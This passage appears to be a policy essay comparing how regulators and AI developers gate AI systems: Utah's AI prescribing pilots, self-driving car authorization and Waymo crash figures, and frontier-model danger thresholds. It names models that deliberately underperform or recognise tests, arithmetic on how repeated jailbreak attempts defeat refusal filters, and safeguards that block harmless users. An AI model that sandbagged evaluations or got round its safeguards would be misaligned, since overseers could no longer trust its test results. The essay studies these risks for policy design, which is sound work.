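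The medicines on Doctronic's list range from vitamin C to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Suppose one group of medicines makes up 1% of requests and the AI gets 15% of them wrong. If physicians reviewed 250 mixed requests, they would have about a 69% chance of seeing no mistakes from that group. The current rule requires a review of 250 renewals within each group, so they would see about 37 mistakes. Collecting those 250 renewals would take around 25,000 requests, so patients who take rarely requested medicines would still have to wait for a physician long after other patients no longer did.

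How the state groups drugs also matters. Doctronic's original list puts paracetamol, asthma inhalers and the steroid prednisone in one class for inflammation and pain. If the state used classes that broad, good results with inhalers could hide a weakness with prednisone.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the cases in which physicians disagreed with the AI and put none above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team found possible weaknesses when people deliberately tried to misuse the system, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. A physician still authorized every request at that stage, so the absence of serious incidents reflects the AI and the physician together. The agreement rates described earlier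 are better evidence about the AI alone.

However, agreement rates don't detect mistakes that the AI and the physician both make. If a patient doesn't mention a new kidney problem, and the physician sees only what the AI saw, both may approve the renewal and the case will count as a success. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the health record held by the patient's usual provider. It weighed the benefits against how little information clinicians often have when they renew prescriptions. That comparison is reasonable for deciding whether the AI is worse than current practice, but it doesn't reveal the cases that both the AI and the physician miss.

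### The medical board's call for a halt

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service had launched. It argued that every renewal requires a new clinical judgement, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

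The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still checking every renewal. It invited the board to look at the agreement rates and how often the AI passed cases to a human. Under the agreement, the board was already due to receive the results of the performance benchmarks.

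The state's answer was a good reason to continue the first phase, since patients had the same protection from a physician as before. It did less to address the later phases, which are the point of the pilot. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the consumer group Public Citizen, warned that human review would become episodic. If physicians check a random 5% of renewals, an average of 20 mistakes will have occurred by the time a physician reviews one. Patients and pharmacists may notice some mistakes sooner, and can ask for a physician at any time.

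Bressman also criticizes the pilot in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), calling it "a flawed regulatory playbook" and urging people to be wary. Support for licensing AI therefore doesn't imply support for Utah's approach.

Utah's office can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason. Under the Cicero bill, a regulator would need substantial evidence to revoke a licence, and the company could challenge the decision in a formal hearing.

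### Acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah went further and let an AI issue initial prescriptions. Patients of Nolla Health scan their faces with an app that costs $4.99 a month. The AI rates the severity of their acne, then uses this rating and their medical history to choose among eight approved topical treatments. The pilot lasts a year and covers only mild to moderate acne.

News reports disagree about the role of doctors. WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) says that doctors must review every case. According to TechSpot, they review the first 100 prescriptions before these go to a pharmacy, those of the next 400 patients afterwards in weekly batches, and at least 10% each month from then on. Both reports can be right about the first two phases, when doctors review every case. But the state's conditions for pilots of this kind include requirements for leaving the first stage,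 so the state evidently doesn't intend doctors to approve every prescription in advance throughout the pilot. TechSpot's account probably describes the whole plan better.

Those conditions are at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed hard stops. Suppose that A and B each handle 100 patients, ten of each case type, and that the physicians are always right. Each system has about a 62% chance of reaching 95% agreement, so the agreement condition doesn't distinguish them. If type 10 consists of hard stops, such as pregnancy, A has about a 60% chance of catching all ten, and B has about a 0.1% chance.

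The second condition is much less demanding when fewer patients have hard stops. If only five of the first 100 patients have one, catching all five rules out only miss rates above 45%. The state could fix this cheaply by testing the AI on a few hundred invented patients with hard stops. The condition also doesn't test for weaknesses that aren't on the list, such as regularly mistaking another skin disease for acne. With mild creams, such a mistake would usually do little harm, though it could delay the right treatment.

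### Which schemes would tell A and B apart

| Scheme | Evidence | What it shows | Who sees it | After authorization | Tells A from B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | Exams, then supervised practice | Average for each competency, plus individual mistakes under supervision | Licensing board and hospitals; the public sees disciplinary action | Yearly tests, local monitoring | Probably, during supervised practice |
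| Cicero Institute | Performance equal to a prudent human provider | The average, unless the regulator asks for more | State regulator | Annual reports, incident reports, audits | Only if the regulator requires results by case type |
| AMA | Evidence for a defined function | Depends on how narrow the function is | Anyone with access to the auditable data | Permission depends on continued performance | Only if type 10 is a separate function |
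| Utah, Doctronic | Physician review of 250 renewals in each medicine group | Performance in each group | State and medical board; the public sees summaries | Review of every renewal, then monthly samples | Yes, if type 10 is a medicine group |
| Utah, acne | 95% agreement, no missed hard stops | The average and a few severe failures | Reviewing physicians and the state | Weekly review, then monthly samples | Only if type 10 consists of hard stops |

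A very high pass mark wouldn't help distinguish the two systems. Legion Health's agreement requires a match rate above 98% on psychiatric medicines, which would probably block both A and B. Blocking B would protect patients from its weakness, but it would also keep them from using B for the nine case types in which it makes no mistakes.

Doctronic's current terms handle B best, because they advance each group of medicines separately. B could take over nine groups while physicians kept checking the tenth. Bressman's scheme could produce the same result if the board wrote the scope narrowly enough, and so could the Cicero bill if the regulator restricted B's licence to certain conditions.

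Even under Doctronic's terms, a weakness that affects patients on every medicine could go undetected. Suppose one patient in ten has kidney disease, and System B gets half of those patients wrong whatever they take. If these patients are spread evenly across the medicines, every medicine group will show about 95% agreement, as it would for System A. Finding the problem would require sorting the same results by illness as well as by medicine.

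## Gates for self-driving cars and frontier AI models

The Cicero Institute's bill would hold clinical AI to the standard of a prudent human provider. Britain has chosen a similar standard for self-driving cars, and the government is still working out what it means in practice.

### A careful and competent driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary assesses whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. A vehicle drives safely if it meets an "acceptably safe standard", and legally if its risk of breaking traffic law is acceptably low. The government must publish principles for making this judgement, and these must aim for self-driving vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall.

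*Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation published in June 2026, sets out draft principles. It was due to close on September 9, according to the law firm CMS. The draft sets the minimum at the level of a careful and competent driver, which is stricter than the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The government had asked the public and the industry to define careful and competent driving, but no clear definition emerged. The draft therefore lists ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and responding to emergency services.

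Some people suggested a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government decided against one, mainly because British trials are too small to show whether a car meets it. Accident rates also vary between types of road, which makes a fair benchmark hard to set, and collision figures are available only after a car is authorized. These are good reasons not to set a maximum crash rate for the first few cars, but they get weaker as fleets grow. The transport secretary will have to report every year on whether the authorized vehicles are meeting the Act's aims.

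Until there are enough data, authorization depends on what Kane calls extrapolation. The consultation assumes that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers in tests, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. British officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use for people. A person who handles a junction well in a driving test can usually recognise a fallen tree or a police officer's hand signal too. As with medical exams, testers can't assume that a machine's skills group together in the same way, so they have to check many more of them directly.

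Under one of the principles, self-driving vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", so a car that protected its passengers at the expense of cyclists could fail even if it reduced total injuries. The draft doesn't specify how large an increase would be disproportionate.

### Permits in the United States

The US government doesn't approve car models before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the states decide who may operate a driverless car. California has required a permit for testing with a safety driver since 2014, and its 2018 rules added one permit for testing without a driver and another for public use. To get the permit for public use, a company had to name the roads and conditions its cars were designed for and certify that the cars could not drive themselves anywhere else. The rules set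 no maximum crash rate, but the company also had to certify that it had tested the cars and was satisfied that they were safe.

A single bad result can end such a permission. In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The state also accused Cruise of misrepresenting how safe its cars were.

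Regulators would struggle to base permits on crash rates. Companies must report crashes to the federal road safety agency, but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that they don't have to report how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but outsiders can't calculate how often other companies' cars crash per mile.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

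Waymo's latest figures, from September 2026, cover 271 million miles without a human driver. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The table shows how Waymo breaks down the difference.

| Type of crash | Compared with human drivers |
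|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% fewer |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% fewer |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% fewer |

If the 841 crashes avoided are 82% of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 1,026 crashes and Waymo had about 185. Waymo's rate is then roughly 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.8 for human drivers. The total distance is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for testing the death rate, but their figure applies only if nobody dies over that distance.

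The comparison is with all human drivers, not just careful and competent ones. But even if careful and competent drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average, Waymo's rate would be 64% lower than theirs, so its fleet average probably meets the British standard, at least on the American streets where it drives.

Waymo made this comparison itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, reached a similar overall result. It studied about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

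Results for individual cities are much less consistent. The table compares the IIHS findings with reductions calculated from the city rates in an earlier edition of Waymo's figures.

| City | Crashes a person would report (IIHS) | Crashes with injuries (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 72% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 89% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 62% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more (small sample) | 81% fewer |

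San Francisco has the largest reduction in one column and nearly the smallest in the other. Both could be right, because the two sources count different crashes over different periods. The size of the reduction also depends heavily on the human benchmark. In Waymo's figures, its cars had almost the same injury rate in San Francisco (0.88 per million miles) as in Los Angeles (0.90). The reduction looks much bigger in San Francisco because the human rate there was 7.91, against 2.39 in Los Angeles. A rule requiring at least 50% fewer crashes in every city could pass or fail the same fleet depending on who calculated the benchmark.

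### What the fleet average hides

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, divided crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven types, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 96% fewer crashes at intersections. This information is useful, but crash types only describe what happened in a crash. They don't show whether the cars do badly in particular types of case, such as driving in fog, near roadworks or when a traffic light is broken.

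Suppose that 1% of the 271 million miles were driven in heavy rain at night, and that Waymo's cars had injury crashes there at three times the human rate. If the human rate is the same there as elsewhere, that would be about 31 crashes. These could all be among the 185 that Waymo had, and the overall reduction would still be 82%. An authority could find this weakness by sorting the crashes and the miles by weather. But sorting wouldn't help much with a condition that makes up one mile in 10,000. The fleet would have driven only about 27,000 miles in it, and a car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would have had about one injury crash.

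The data also cover only the places where the cars drive, which Quartz (2026) notes are urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. This is no objection to authorizing the cars for those roads, but the 82% figure shouldn't count as evidence of how they would perform in a snowy village.

Self-driving cars can cause harm without crashing. A Verge report copied on thevergetoday.pages.dev describes a driverless Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March. Crash statistics rarely include such incidents, but a behavioural test like Britain's could at least check for them, since one of its principles covers emergency services.

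### Gates for competence and gates for danger

A gate for competence tests how badly a system can perform. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, also need gates for danger, which test how much harm a system could do at its best. An average understates the risk in both cases. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in 30% of attempts has a low average, but an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

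The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has produced figures of this kind. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10. The table is based on the assumptions that those shares are the true success rates and that attempts are independent.

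| Success rate per attempt | Succeeds in all of five attempts | Succeeds in at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 83% |
| 60% | 8% | 99% |

The middle column shows pass^5, and the last shows pass@5, the measure that matters for danger. By these measures, the early version would have been far too unreliable to employ but still a serious threat. Pass@5 overstates the threat when a failed attempt alerts the defenders, and understates it when an attacker can make hundreds of attempts.

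A competence test wrongly passes a weak system when it is too easy, whereas a danger test wrongly passes a dangerous one when it is too hard or gives the model poor tools. A model that deliberately does badly would fail a competence test but pass a danger test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

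### Capability thresholds

Developers base their gates for danger on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two. A model is "High" if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. Mathrubhumi describes the Critical level in cybersecurity as the ability to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach that level, and OpenAI delayed public access to it.

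Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework covers abilities such as helping with cyberattacks and manipulating people on a large scale. It uses early-warning tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level. The gap between the alert and the critical level serves the same purpose as the extra strength that a concrete supplier aims for, although nobody has a formula for how big the gap should be.

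Anthropic publishes risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The August 2026 report updates two thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Its main argument consists of claims, for example that the expected harm from known misalignment (unwanted goals or behaviour) is "low" and that some hidden forms of misalignment are "very unlikely". Readers can examine the reasons for each claim, but the claims don't include a figure that an outside authority could test.

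Developers can usually still release a model that crosses one of these thresholds, but the decision then depends on whether the safeguards are good enough rather than whether the model is dangerous. Developers write their own thresholds, decide when a model has reached them, and can revise them. Some revision is inevitable in such a new field, but it would be more convincing if an outsider had to agree to it.

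### Twelve attempts on one network

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute published the results of its hardest cybersecurity test so far. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number of attempts and the typical cost.

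| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had no human help, but the institute had switched off their cybersecurity safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the result therefore doesn't show that users of the public version could break into a real company. Switching off the safeguards was still right for this test, because the Critical threshold concerns what the model itself can do. The missing defenders and the head start are more serious limitations, because they made the task easier than a real attack.

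Twelve successes in 12 attempts give 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is at least 78%, but they are weak evidence about other networks. The test was like a medical exam that gives one candidate the same case twelve times, which would be poor evidence for a licence. The results are much better evidence for a gate for danger, where the main question is whether the model can do such a thing at all. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. This seems right, because the network was well protected and the models got in without help.

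Tests on a wider range of targets show that the ability has limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 63% of attempts at easy challenges and 39% at hard ones, but never solved a challenge in the hardest category, Elite. It solved 20 of 22 shorter tasks at least once. If a developer reported only average success rates, the model would look less dangerous than this last figure suggests.

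GPT-5.6 Sol's failures can't prove that it is safe, because someone with better tools or more patience might have got it to succeed. The same doubt remains about any model that passes a gate for danger.

Once a model is over the threshold, its safeguards become the gate. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This refusal rate is also an average. If every trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried 20 would have an 83% chance of getting help at least once. In practice, some tricks may hardly ever work and others may work nearly always. OpenAI also monitors use and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, which should catch some people who keep trying.

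### One model for two groups of users

A developer can also give different users different levels of permission. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products, released on November 9, that share one underlying model.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Strong ones for cybersecurity and biology | Looser in some areas |
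| Users | Anyone | Organisations that apply and pass a check |
| Intended use | General | Cybersecurity and biomedical research |

Testing the underlying model can't distinguish Fable from Mythos, because their abilities are the same. Anthropic authorizes a combination of model, safeguards and users. Fable's safety depends mostly on how well its safeguards work, while Mythos's depends more on how well Anthropic checks applicants and whether they keep their accounts secure.

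This arrangement is like excluding type 10 from System B's scope for most users but not for specialists. A single yes-or-no decision would either deny the model to hospitals and security teams or give everyone its full abilities.

The safeguards also block people who mean no harm. When Anthropic launched the first version in June, it sent blocked questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the share of affected sessions at under 5% and acknowledged that some of the questions were harmless. Suppose the safeguards interrupt 4% of a million sessions and only 100 of the million are dangerous. Even if the safeguards catch every dangerous session, 399 out of every 400 interrupted sessions are harmless.

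Anthropic has since both tightened and loosened this gate. A jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, led the US government to impose export controls on the models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that they returned in July with a new filter that blocks that jailbreak more than 99% of the time. The figure covers one known jailbreak, so it doesn't show how often an unknown one might work. In August, the company cut blocks in biology by about 85% but kept them for subjects such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic could loosen the filter topic by topic because it could see where the false alarms were, which an overall block rate would not have shown.

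### What public rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their use. Developers must test against measures and probability thresholds that they set in advance. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. These duties would reveal some of the competence distribution. But the Act doesn't quantify "appropriate", so a developer could set a threshold of 90% for the average, which both A and B would meet.

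*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys. Cars are mostly outside these duties because they have their own approval rules.

The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including by trying to make the models misbehave in tests. An accompanying code of practice asks developers to define levels of risk and explain which ones they consider acceptable. Developers therefore still decide how much risk is acceptable, although the European Commission, which has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, can challenge their decisions.

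The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. (The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor could use such standards to check whether a company follows its own procedures, including its capability thresholds. Unless the standards also set a limit on risk, a company with a very permissive threshold could pass the audit by following its procedures carefully.
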